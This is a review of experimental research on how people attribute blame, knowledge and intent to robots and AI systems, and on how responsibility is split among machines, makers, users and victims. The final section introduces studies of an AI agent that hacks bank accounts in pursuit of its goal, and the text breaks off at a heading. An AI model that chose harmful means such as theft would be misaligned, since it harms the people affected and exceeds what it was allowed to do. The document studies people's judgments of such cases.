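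On average, people attributed less responsibility to the machine than to the human, with a *g* of −0.51 (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.30; *g* is *d* with a small correction for sample size). The average is less informative about any particular case, because Zhou and colleagues attribute about 82% of the variation among the results to real differences between studies. If the 12 studies carry roughly equal weight, these figures imply that most true effects lie between about −1.1 and slightly above zero. The machine would therefore get far less responsibility than the human in some settings and about the same in others.

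The average also doesn't directly measure whether people blame machines less, because it combines credit for good results with blame for bad ones. Zhou and colleagues included only studies in which participants interacted with the machine or human, or imagined doing so, and excluded studies in which they only observed. People who read about a stranger's car crash are observers, so a lower average for responsibility doesn't contradict the extra blame that Franklin and colleagues found for lone automated drivers.

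The average difference between machines and humans was −0.63 in the nine studies where people imagined the interaction, and −0.19 (confidence interval −0.59 to 0.21) in the three where they actually interacted with a partner. This may be because people treat a machine more like a person when it is in front of them. But all the imagined interactions took place online and all the real ones in a laboratory, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of a live partner from that of the setting. Three studies are also too few to show that the difference between machines and humans disappears in real interactions.

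## Whether people ascribe real intent to machines, from 2021

Much of the evidence so far relies on ratings of what a machine knew, wanted or intended. These ratings matter in the Path Model, where observers ask different questions about an intentional act than about an accident. But someone who agrees that "the robot knew" may literally believe that the robot has knowledge, or may be talking loosely, as people do when they say that a car "wants" to turn left. They may also have no view about the robot's mind and agree only because the story or the question suggested it. Since 2021, several experiments have helped to distinguish between these possibilities.

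### The robot and the fertilizer

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave each of 513 Americans one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis is either an employee, a subcontracting firm, or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. Jarvis uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater, and either knows about this side effect or doesn't. In half the versions, the season is dry and many people in the area become seriously ill. In the other half, heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody gets sick.

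Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. They also rated how much they agreed that Jarvis knew the groundwater would suffer and that Jarvis wanted to pollute it. Stuart and Kneer treat the "knew" rating as a measure of recklessness, or knowingly running a serious risk. The table shows how much of the variation in each rating each factor explained, after setting aside the other factors' effects.

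| What people rated | Whether Jarvis knew | Whether people fell ill | Human, company or robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 18.9% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Blame | 21.9% | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| "Jarvis knew" | 57.4% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| "Jarvis wanted to" | 13.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

People thought the action was about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. They also agreed that the robot knew about the pollution when the story described it as knowing. On average, they disagreed that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater in all three cases, but less strongly when Jarvis knew what would happen.

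People blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less than either, though the difference was unclear when the robot knew nothing and nobody fell ill. In an earlier draft, Stuart and Kneer had predicted that the robot would get the least blame because readers would doubt that it really knew anything. But people rated the robot's knowledge hardly lower than the others', so doubt about its knowledge can't explain much of the difference in blame.

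Descriptions of this result vary, even by the same researchers. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart list the experiment among those in which people blamed an AI system more than a human, though the result was the opposite. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports a similar pattern in the United States, Japan and Germany. People thought an action equally wrong whether a human or a robot pilot did it, but held the robot much less responsible (*d* between 0.62 and 1.22).

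The most surprising finding was that people blamed the robot less when its action made people ill than when it did no harm. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. When the employee or the company didn't know about the pollution, people blamed them more if somebody fell ill, just as Cushman's readers blamed Jenny more when her partner got burned. The robot's inverse effect had *p* = 0.047 when it knew about the pollution and 0.078 when it didn't. These two comparisons involve different people, and combining them gives a *p* of about 0.008, so the effect is hard to attribute to chance. But nobody had predicted it, and it did not reappear in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, where 347 people read a similar fertilizer story about robots only and the outcome had no detectable effect on how much they blamed the robot (*p* = 0.42).

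Stuart and Kneer suspect that once people get hurt, readers look for a human to hold responsible and play down the robot's guilt. Another result fits this idea. When Jarvis knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants rated the robot as knowing less than the employee (*p* = 0.027), although they had all just read that Jarvis knew. No such difference appeared when nobody got sick. If this result holds up, people's agreement that "the robot knew" depends partly on whom they want to blame, as Alicke's model would predict.

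### Knowing and "knowing"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett says that people take the "intentional stance" when they predict something's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Saying that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes is quicker than describing its sensors and software, and the speaker need not think the car has desires. Stuart and Kneer reasoned that people who talk about robots this way would switch to more careful wording if they had the chance.

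They therefore showed participants the story again and asked them to rate four statements on one screen: Jarvis *knew* about the pollution, *"knew"* about it (in quotation marks), *had information* about it, and *was aware* of it. The wording made little difference, and there was no sign that it mattered more for the robot than for the employee or the company (*p* = 0.39). Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really do ascribe knowledge to robots and are unwilling to treat it as just a metaphor.

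The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Participants did not have to choose between the statements, so someone who thinks that a robot only stores information could agree with all four. An employee who knows about the pollution literally knows, so readers who take the quotation marks around "knew" to mean "not really" should reject that statement for the employee, but apparently they didn't. Among people who read about the robot, ratings of the two "knew" statements had a correlation of 0.97, so most of them probably ignored the quotation marks. Asking people to pick the best statement would have been a better test.

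*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* provides better evidence that people consider what a machine can know. Kneer and Stuart described three versions of the robot, all aware of a 20% risk that the fertilizer would pollute the groundwater. The simplest had concepts such as "potato" and "yield" but none for pollution or human health. The second had those concepts too, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The third also had something like emotions.

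People rated the simplest robot as much less aware than the other two that it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it less. The robot's abilities explained about 35% of the variation in the knowledge ratings. Adding emotions made no detectable difference. Participants seem to have asked whether a robot with no concept of health could know about a danger to it, as people would if they took the word "know" seriously. They did not merely repeat the word "aware" from the story. But they could reason this way only because the story listed the robot's concepts, and people rarely have such a list for a real system.

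### The side-effect effect

In the fertilizer story, the pollution is a side effect of trying to grow more potatoes. Stuart and Kneer's draft lists a question about whether Jarvis polluted the groundwater intentionally, but neither version of the paper gives the answers. They would have been useful because people judge the intent behind side effects in an unexpected way.

The philosopher Joshua Knobe demonstrated this in 2003 with a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. According to *Cold Side-Effect Effect* (Díaz, Viciana and Gomila, 2017), 82% of readers said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.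 Other readers saw the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and 77% of them said he did not help the environment intentionally.

Knobe's sample was small, with 78 people in a Manhattan park, but he found nearly the same difference with a second story, about a lieutenant and his soldiers. In that story, 77% of his readers called the harmful side effect intentional and 30% the helpful one, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which recreates classic experiments with simulated participants. Díaz and colleagues report that other researchers have since found the effect across age groups and cultures, and even among people who judge both chairmen at once.

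The chairman foresees the side effect and is indifferent to it in both versions, so people's moral judgments seem to affect whether they see intent. The Path Model describes influence mainly in the other direction, from intent to blame. Knobe thinks that moral considerations are part of what people mean by "intentionally". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarizes a proposal by Uttich and Lombrozo, who trace the effect to broken norms of any kind, moral or not. Others, following Alicke, argue that people want to blame the chairman and justify this by exaggerating his intent. Díaz and colleagues found no sign that anger produces the effect. Readers who were more prone to anger were, if anything, slightly less likely to call the harm intentional. Díaz and colleagues think an unemotional wish to blame could still play a part.

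*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a technical definition of intention for AI agents that excludes side effects. If a robot surgeon operates to save a patient and the patient dies, the robot caused the death but did not intend it. By this definition, the chairman did not intentionally harm the environment either, although four in five of Knobe's readers said that he did. An engineer and a member of the public could therefore agree on everything an AI system did and still disagree about whether it intended the harm.

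### Side effects caused by robots

*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) tested whether people treat a robot like Knobe's chairman, using seven vignette experiments in which a human's or a robot's action had good or bad consequences. Some vignettes contained mentalistic descriptions, which attribute beliefs, wants or attitudes to an agent, such as "the robot did not care". The researchers later removed this wording and clarified their question about moral responsibility.

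| | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| With mentalistic descriptions | More responsibility for bad consequences, but no difference in intent | More responsibility and more intent for bad consequences |
| Without them, and with the clearer question | More intent and praise for good consequences | More intent and praise for good consequences |

With the mentalistic wording, people held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but didn't rate the bad ones as more intentional. This is consistent with the Path Model, since people also blame agents for accidents. Some participants may also have taken "responsible" to mean only that the robot caused the outcome. Either way, the result doesn't suggest the exaggeration of the robot's intent that Alicke's model might predict.

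Without the mentalistic wording, the usual asymmetry reversed for both agents. The researchers suggest that people assume the best about an agent unless the story gives it a blameworthy attitude. Knobe's chairman shows such an attitude when he says he doesn't care. His indifference makes the harm look worse and gives people a reason to deny him credit for the help. Leaving it out of the story removes both effects, which could explain the reversal.

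The researchers changed both the story's mentalistic wording and the question about responsibility, so the wording may not explain the whole reversal. But they did not clarify the question about intent, so the change in the intent ratings probably came more from the story. The reversal also occurred for humans, so the problem is not limited to robots. When a story describes an agent's attitude, ratings of intent partly measure how people respond to that attitude, which makes them weak evidence of what people would see in the same behavior without a narrator.

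Bad behavior can still make a robot look more intentional. Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, gave 30 people in Germany invented information about 18 real robots, for example that one reported children to the secret police. Participants then rated each robot's behavior on a scale from −50 (mechanistic) to 50 (intentional). Robots with a bad reputation scored about 10 points higher than robots with a neutral one, while a good reputation made no clear difference. The average across all robots was still slightly on the mechanistic side, at −7. The harm was part of these robots' job rather than a side effect, which may be why the result differs from that of the seven experiments.

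### Whether a robot can lie

Lying is a useful test because it normally requires the speaker to believe one thing and say another. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) asked 333 Americans about Ken, a hotel receptionist described as either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. Ken knows that Mary, the manager, does paperwork on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to be disturbed. When a guest asks to see her, Ken thinks she is in her office but says she is not in the hotel. She is in her office in half the versions, but in the other half she has just gone out on errands, so what Ken says happens to be true.

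The table shows the share of participants who answered yes to each question. The percentages for intent and actual deception come from converting Kneer's regression results.

| | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true by accident | Robot, true by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Ken actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

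When the statement was false, people judged the robot and the human almost identically. They also blamed the two equally for lying, whether or not the statement was true. Kneer concludes that the everyday concept of lying applies to robots as it does to people.

The one difference between the robot and the human appeared when Ken's statement happened to be true. In that version, 97% of participants saw an intention to deceive in the human, but only 78% saw one in the robot. The guest had not ended up with a false belief, so participants had little basis for their judgment except Ken's state of mind. People may rely less on a robot's supposed intention when the outcome doesn't support it. However, the human figure was unusually high, and the robot figure did not change significantly between the two versions.

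Kneer's story tells participants less about the robot's intent than the fertilizer story does. It describes what Ken knows and thinks, but participants had to infer the intention to deceive. Most did, and the inference was easy because there are few other reasons to tell a guest the opposite of what one believes. The experiment shows that people draw ordinary conclusions from a robot's beliefs once they accept that it has them. Because the narrator supplied those beliefs, the experiment can't show whether people would have attributed them to the robot on their own.

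### Quick descriptions of a robot

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour*, showed people short picture sequences of the humanoid robot iCub and asked them to choose between two descriptions of each. In one example, the mentalistic description was that iCub understood that a girl wanted the ball, and the mechanical one was that iCub tracked her hand movements. They measured which description people chose and how long they took.

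In the first of four experiments, 79 people saw either a mechanical or a mentalistic description and then decided whether to switch to the other. They were about 0.37 seconds faster to switch from mechanical to mentalistic than the reverse. In the other three experiments, participants also had to memorize a simple or complex pattern of black and white squares. If people think of robots in mentalistic terms by default and need effort to correct this, a harder memory task should favor the mentalistic descriptions.

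The results partly support this idea. When people held a complex pattern in mind while looking at the pictures and choosing a description, they chose mentalistic descriptions about 0.21 seconds faster than mechanical ones. With a simple pattern, neither was reliably faster. When people held a complex pattern in mind only while looking at the pictures, mentalistic descriptions were about 0.40 seconds faster, but a second analysis that combined speed and choice did not confirm this. When the memory task began after the pictures, neither was reliably faster. Spatola and colleagues conclude that the mentalistic interpretation forms early, as people first make sense of what they see.

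The harder task slightly raised the share of mentalistic descriptions people chose in the last experiment, but not in the other two. So the experiments are mainly about speed, and people don't necessarily believe the description they choose quickly. A sentence about wanting a ball may be easier to match to a picture than one about tracking a hand. The researchers excluded pairs of sentences that differed greatly in length, but did not include a comparison with a human doing the same things, which would have shown whether the speed advantage had anything to do with robots.

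Maier and colleagues' brain recordings also suggest a mixed response. Negative information about a robot changed brain activity linked to face perception within 130 to 180 milliseconds. It did not change the early emotional response, which such information usually changes when people see human faces. They conclude that people treat robots as intentional agents at some stages of perception and as mindless machines at others.

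### Belief, manner of speaking or artefact

People don't seem to apply a general belief in machine minds to every situation. In a study by Banks, cited by Stuart and Kneer, roughly 60% of participants said, when asked directly, that a particular robot did not have a mind. Yet in indirect tests, people attributed mental states to robots and humans equally when the two behaved alike. Kneer also notes that people are unwilling to say that an AI system wanted to make a painting, or believed it was making one, even when they accept that the painting is art.

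The painting result also fits poorly with the idea that mental words are just a convenient way of talking. If "wanted" is a handy way to describe what a robot receptionist does, it should be equally handy for a program that paints. Perhaps people avoid the word because they don't want to call the program an artist, but then they are choosing words partly for what those words would commit them to, not just out of a loose habit of speech. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* is also hard to explain as mere talk, because participants inferred a lasting disposition from behavior more strongly for a robot than for a human, and were more confident about it.

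However, people can respond socially to a machine without believing it has a mind. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* describes people who hesitate to hurt a machine they know is not alive. People are quick to describe machines in mental terms, which fits a social response better than a considered belief.

People give humans and robots nearly equal ratings for knowledge, probably because of the stories and questions, since both groups have just read that the agent knows. In Maninger and Shank's short scenes, by contrast, people saw intent much less often in the machines' acts than in the humans'. But people also use mental language without a questionnaire prompting them. Stuart and Kneer cite work by de Graaf and Malle in which people spontaneously explained robots' actions by mental states, although they mentioned needs and wants less often than they did for humans.

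The evidence best supports a modest version of the view that people mean it literally when they say a machine knows or intends something. People readily accept that a machine in a story knows something, and then reason about it much as they would about a human. There is much less evidence that they would, on reflection, credit a real machine with knowledge or intent if nobody had suggested it. A direct test would tell some readers that "the robot knew" and others that "the robot's software calculated a high risk", then ask both groups to choose between a literal and a metaphorical description.

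Whether people mean such words literally may not matter much for blame. In the fertilizer story, people blamed agents more when it described them as knowing about the pollution, and this was broadly true of the robot too. An incident report that says a real system "knew" about a danger could affect readers the same way, whatever they believe about machine minds.

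## How blame is divided among the machine, its makers and its users

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave Covid vaccine doses to only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, while some administrators and remote workers made the list. Its leaders apologized and pointed to a "very complex" algorithm, and some protesters chanted that the algorithm sucked. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, uses the case to introduce a problem that most of the earlier experiments leave out. When people blame an algorithm, they may excuse those who designed it, chose to use it or could have checked its results. Researchers who ask about everyone involved are often testing the worry that people will find nobody fit to punish, or the worry that they will punish whoever was most directly involved.

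### The retribution gap and the moral crumple zone

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, starts from evidence that people who see a harm look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. As robots do more without supervision, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish someone. Danaher argues that often nobody will deserve the punishment, and calls this mismatch the retribution gap. The robot probably lacks the beliefs and intentions that guilt requires. Its makers neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk, because a robot that learns can behave in ways they could not foresee. Any blame they still bear is slight and shared among a large team.

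Strict liability or an insurance fund can compensate the victim, but neither closes the gap, because neither identifies someone to blame. Danaher also considers holding senior managers responsible for their robots, as armies hold commanders responsible for their troops, but this can be unfair. After the Second World War, the Japanese commander Tomoyuki Yamashita was convicted and executed for his troops' crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about them.

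Danaher fears that people will make scapegoats of the innocent, or lose faith in the law when courts punish nobody. Because people tend to blame humanlike robots, companies could also design robots that draw blame away from the company. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, recast the problem as a "satisfaction gap" between the punishment the public expects and what the law can do to an AI, and note that researchers have barely studied those expectations. Some anecdotal evidence of frustration comes from Arizona, where people attacked self-driving cars and harassed their passengers after an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022, *Hiding Behind Machines*), though the attackers may have had other reasons to resent the cars.

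The other worry is that people find someone to blame too easily. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in one crucial tank, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters.

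Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. The certification rules for autopilots also encourage people to blame the pilot. Under these rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

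The Therac-25 accidents were an exception to this pattern. In the 1980s, this radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The machine's operators could not have seen the error, and investigators had been at work for months before the public heard of it. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicized accident.

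Elish's cases illustrate the idea well but cannot show how common it is, and the operators in both accidents did make serious mistakes. Experiments can test whether people blame an operator who had little control. They can test only part of Danaher's argument, because no survey can establish who deserves punishment, but they can show whether people have trouble finding someone to blame.

### Dividing responsibility into percentages

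In the first of Joo's three studies, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real incidents. In one, a man searches his photos for gorillas and the program, called Mia, returns pictures of his African American friends. Participants divided the responsibility among four parties, giving an average of 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company and 17% to the government.

People readily held humans responsible, giving the programmer and the company three-quarters of the responsibility between them. But this is only weak evidence against a retribution gap. The shares had to total 100%, so participants could not leave any responsibility unassigned. The makers could also have foreseen most of these failures, whereas Danaher's argument concerns behavior that nobody could have foreseen.

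People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share of the blame (correlations of 0.36 for perceived agency and 0.39 for perceived experience) and the company a smaller one (−0.19 and −0.23). Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale went with about 3.8 percentage points more blame for the AI and 3 points less for the company. The answer format partly explains this, since giving the AI more blame meant giving someone else less. It does not explain why the company's share fell rather than the programmer's.

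These are correlations, so Joo then ran two experiments that varied how human the AI seemed. In one, 163 people read about an AI that allocated vaccines or censored news, then rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. Half read about a plain program and half about a humanlike AI, such as Tay, a tall 30-year-old who enjoys hiking, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. In the other experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the parties. The humanlike version was Tony, who plays the guitar.

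| | Fault (1–7), plain AI | Fault (1–7), humanlike AI | Share, plain AI | Share, humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6% | 10% |
| Programmer | 5.8 | 6.1 | 23% | 25% |
| Company | 5.6 | 6.0 | 29% | 23% |
| Government | 5.0 | 5.2 | 11% | 11% |
| AI management team | not asked | not asked | 31% | 30% |

The humanlike descriptions increased blame for the AI in both experiments. When people rated each party separately, the ratings of all parties, including the company, rose slightly, but only the AI's increase was statistically significant. The company's share of the blame fell only when people had to divide 100% of it among the parties.

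Even that fall is uncertain. Joo used one-sided tests, which gave *p* = 0.04 for the rise in the AI's blame and 0.045 for the fall in the company's. The usual two-sided tests would give between 0.08 and 0.09. The story also said that Tony had situational awareness and could make intentional decisions, which gives readers a reason to blame the AI that is unrelated to guitars. Dawtry and Callan's experiment with the armed robot had the same problem, because the more advanced robot was also more capable.

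In a thesis, *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, the correlational and experimental results also differed. Participants read that an advisor on a healthcare platform had given a user wrong medical advice, which cost the user money. Describing an AI advisor in humanized language made no significant difference, but people who saw deeper human qualities in the advisor tended to blame the platform less. A few words may be too weak to change how much of a mind people see. Or people inclined to see minds in machines may differ from others in ways that also affect how they judge companies.

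### Mentioning the engineers

The stories in Joo's first two studies described what the AI did but included little about the people behind it, which may affect whom readers blame. In Shank and DeSanti's study of news stories, a bad outcome made the AI, but not its programmer, seem more in the wrong. Readers may not think about the programmer unless somebody mentions one.

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 Americans the mine train dilemma to test how mentioning a robot's makers affects people's judgments. Some participants judged a repairman and some judged a repair robot. Others read that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and judged either the robot or the engineers' decision to program it to divert the train.

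| Whom people judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot alike, which fits the later finding by Malle's team that people apply similar norms to both. Mentioning the engineers lowered the share who would permit the robot to divert the train by about nine percentage points (*p* = 0.029). With roughly 250 people in each group, the true drop could plausibly be between 1 and 17 points. The difference between the engineers themselves and the robot was borderline (*p* = 0.053), though the difference in what they should do was clearer (*p* = 0.001).

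Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a rule, since a programmed choice applies to every future runaway train. Or they may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. Participants' written reasons slightly support the second explanation. Complaints that robots lack moral agency were the main theme for 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot and 7.6% of those who judged the plain one. The difference amounts to about a dozen people, and a language model sorted the reasons into themes.

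Chen and Xie measured permissibility, not blame. Their participants never learned what the robot did or how many miners died, and Cushman's results suggest that the outcome affects blame much more than permissibility. However, people blame only when they think someone has broken a norm, and more of them seem to think so when they know that engineers arranged the choice in advance. A story that leaves the makers out may therefore reduce the number of people who blame anyone. The experiment also didn't specify what "programmed" meant. People might be more lenient toward engineers who trained a system on data than toward those who wrote an explicit rule to sacrifice the miner.

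### Jurors who may not blame the AI

American courts cannot assign fault to an AI system, so Nguyen and colleagues studied where jurors would shift the blame they would otherwise give it. Each of their 199 mock jurors judged two of four cases. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

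In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so most often when a manuscript leaked (40% of judgments) or business data vanished (37%), and less often in the cases of a fake kidnapping (16%) and a harmful weight-loss plan (10%). The deployer had contributed to the harm in the first two cases but not in the last two. If people blamed an AI mainly because they couldn't find a company to blame, they should have blamed it more often in the last two. The cases also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

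Jurors who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they use every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the case. The correlations with blame were 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and neither was significant. Joo found stronger correlations, but asked about the mind of the particular AI that had just done something wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when fault moves from the AI to the victim or the user. They report that this happened in 73% or 27% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on what they count as leakage. Three jurors in the manuscript case illustrate the difference. All three began with the same division of fault, which gave the AI 15%.

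| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave all 15 of the AI's points to the deployer, so there was no leakage. Juror B gave the deployer only 7 of them and split the other 8 between the victim and the user. The stricter standard requires the deployer to absorb all the points, so it counts Juror B's judgment as leakage, along with 71 of 97 such judgments (73%).

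But Juror B may not have changed their mind about anyone. Without the AI, the first three shares add up to 85, and dividing each by 0.85 brings the total back to 100. This gives the victim 11.8%, the deployer 47.1% and the user 41.2%, which round to Juror B's answer. By the looser standard, which allows for this rescaling, only Juror C's blame leaked. Juror C gave the victim and the user about 17 points more than rescaling would, and blamed the deployer less than before. Blame also leaked by this standard in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), leaving out two that had given the AI all the fault and so had no other shares to rescale.

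The 73% figure depends on a view about who ought to pay. American law gives that view some support, because an employer is usually liable for an employee's whole share of the fault. But about a quarter of the 97 judgments come from the two cases in which the deployer did nothing to cause the harm, and a juror who assigns the AI's share to the user in those cases is not obviously wrong.

The 27% is better evidence that some jurors shifted blame toward the victim or the user, but it may still be too high, because people often change their answers a little when asked the same question twice. No group divided the blame a second time with the AI still on the list, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from removing the AI.

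Small shifts in blame can still cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose the manuscript's author lost $100,000 and the court deducts the author's own share of the fault. The author could recover $90,000 under Juror A's division but only $75,000 under Juror C's. If each defendant pays only its own share, the deployer owes $55,000 under Juror A's division and $30,000 under Juror C's, and the author must try to collect the rest from the user.

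Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose letting victims collect the full award from any careless deployer or user of generative AI, a rule called joint and several liability. This would protect a victim when the user can't pay, but not when the blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments by the stricter standard.

Jurors who know about such a rule might invent fault for a rich company. In a third round, Nguyen and colleagues explained rules under which a small change in the percentages of fault could greatly change the payment, and showed jurors the sums as they typed. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the relevant threshold. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's right to compensation, and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation.

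### Who should pay

People who blame an AI may still expect humans to pay for what it did. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2023) asked 572 people how much users and developers should pay in legal damages, using 37 of the stories from *How Humans Judge Machines*. Participants said that both should pay and that developers should pay more. The amounts varied widely between stories and depended partly on how wrong the machine's action seemed and whether it had a victim.

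Developers might owe more because people think they are more at fault, or just because they have more money. Research by Valerie Hans, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, favors the first explanation. Hans found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, and found no support for the idea that jurors make corporations pay simply because they are rich. Hans studied ordinary lawsuits, so the same may not be true of AI developers.

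Danaher's worry remains even when people expect developers to pay damages. Damages compensate the victim, but a person can accept that a company owes money and still want to see someone punished.

### The human nearest the machine

Ethical and legal analyses often hold that people should not be held responsible for harm they can't control, as Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) note in *Not in Control, but Liable?* If Elish is right, the public doesn't always follow this principle. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports a direct test. In its scenario, a hospital's AI system, Astra, wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Depending on the version, a nurse has to approve each of Astra's decisions, can step in when necessary, or has no control once the system is running.

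In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse's responsibility depended strongly on having some control (*d* above 1.39), not simply on being nearby. When the nurse had no control, the responsibility ratings for the IT staff who designed the system and the board that commissioned it also changed, presumably rising as the nurse's fell. Astra's responsibility was about the same in all three versions.

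Participants assigned almost equal blame to a nurse who approves every decision and a nurse who steps in only when necessary. An official power to intervene may therefore attract about as much blame as making the decision, even if the person could hardly have used it in time. Elish points out that people are bad at taking over in an emergency at the last minute.

In the second experiment, with 520 people, the system was either well or badly designed for human control. In a well-designed system, the AI responds to the reasons that the people in charge consider decisive, and at least one person understands what it can and can't do. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the system was badly designed, though the design explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in those ratings. It made no detectable difference to how responsible they held the nurse.

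This result supports half of Elish's idea. People did not excuse the nurse when others had built a system that was hard to control. But they also blamed those others more for the bad design, so the nurse did not shield them from blame. The evidence from shared-control cars is also mixed, because the extra blame for the human nearly vanished in the nationally representative sample.

### Whether blaming the machine excuses its makers

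A company might escape blame by using a machine instead of a person. Bigman and colleagues found some evidence of this. People were less likely to hold a company legally liable when its algorithm discriminated than when an employee did. Feier and colleagues tested a similar idea with real money and 149 participants at a German university.

Participants solved logic puzzles, then chose whether to use their own answers to determine another participant's bonus or delegate the task to another person or to an algorithm about as accurate as the people in the room. The person affected could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4, and had to say in advance what they would do after each possible choice and result.

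After a bad result, people who had relied on the algorithm received an average of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for those who had used their own answers (*p* = 0.041). Delegating to a person brought no clear advantage (€0.83 against €0.73). Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment, and warn that companies could take advantage of this.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The benefit of delegating was 44 cents with the algorithm and 10 cents with a person, and a rough calculation from the reported *p*-values suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. People who used the algorithm also received 32 cents more after a *good* result. That difference was not significant, but it suggests that participants may simply have approved of using the algorithm. Participants did not exploit any advantage, since they delegated to the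 algorithm only slightly more often than to a person (56% against 46%).

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 people in total, which suggest that people do not have a fixed amount of blame to divide, so blaming a machine need not leave less blame for its makers and users. People blamed designers and users more when they thought the harm was more serious or less fair, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI. Blame for the AI depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine was appropriate at all. Whether the AI could explain its decisions did not affect how much people blamed the AI, its designers or its users.

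People thus seem to use different criteria for machines and for the humans behind them, and someone who blames the machine can blame its designer just as much. The hospital study is consistent with this, because the humans' responsibility changed while Astra's stayed the same. Shank and DeSanti's results are harder to reconcile with this, but the studies used different stories and questions, and nobody seems to have tested which difference matters.

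The best evidence that blaming a machine reduces the blame on its makers is still Joo's experiment in which people divided 100% of the blame and the company's share fell. Joo's other experiment, which used separate ratings, found no such fall, but it also used different stories. Giving everyone the same story and randomly varying how they answer would show whether the answer format explains the difference. If it does, a newspaper reader can be angry at both an AI and the company that built it. Jurors do have to divide 100%, but they can't assign any of it to the AI, and some who would have blamed it may blame the victim more instead.

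## Blame when an AI agent chooses harmful means

An AI agent is a system that works toward a goal through a series of actions with little supervision. Even when its goal is harmless, it may choose a harmful way to reach it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants to study how people judge such a case. All five used the same basic story, in which a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, at a cost of millions of dollars, and investigators trace the theft to a conversation with a user named Henry Brown.

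### Who chose the theft

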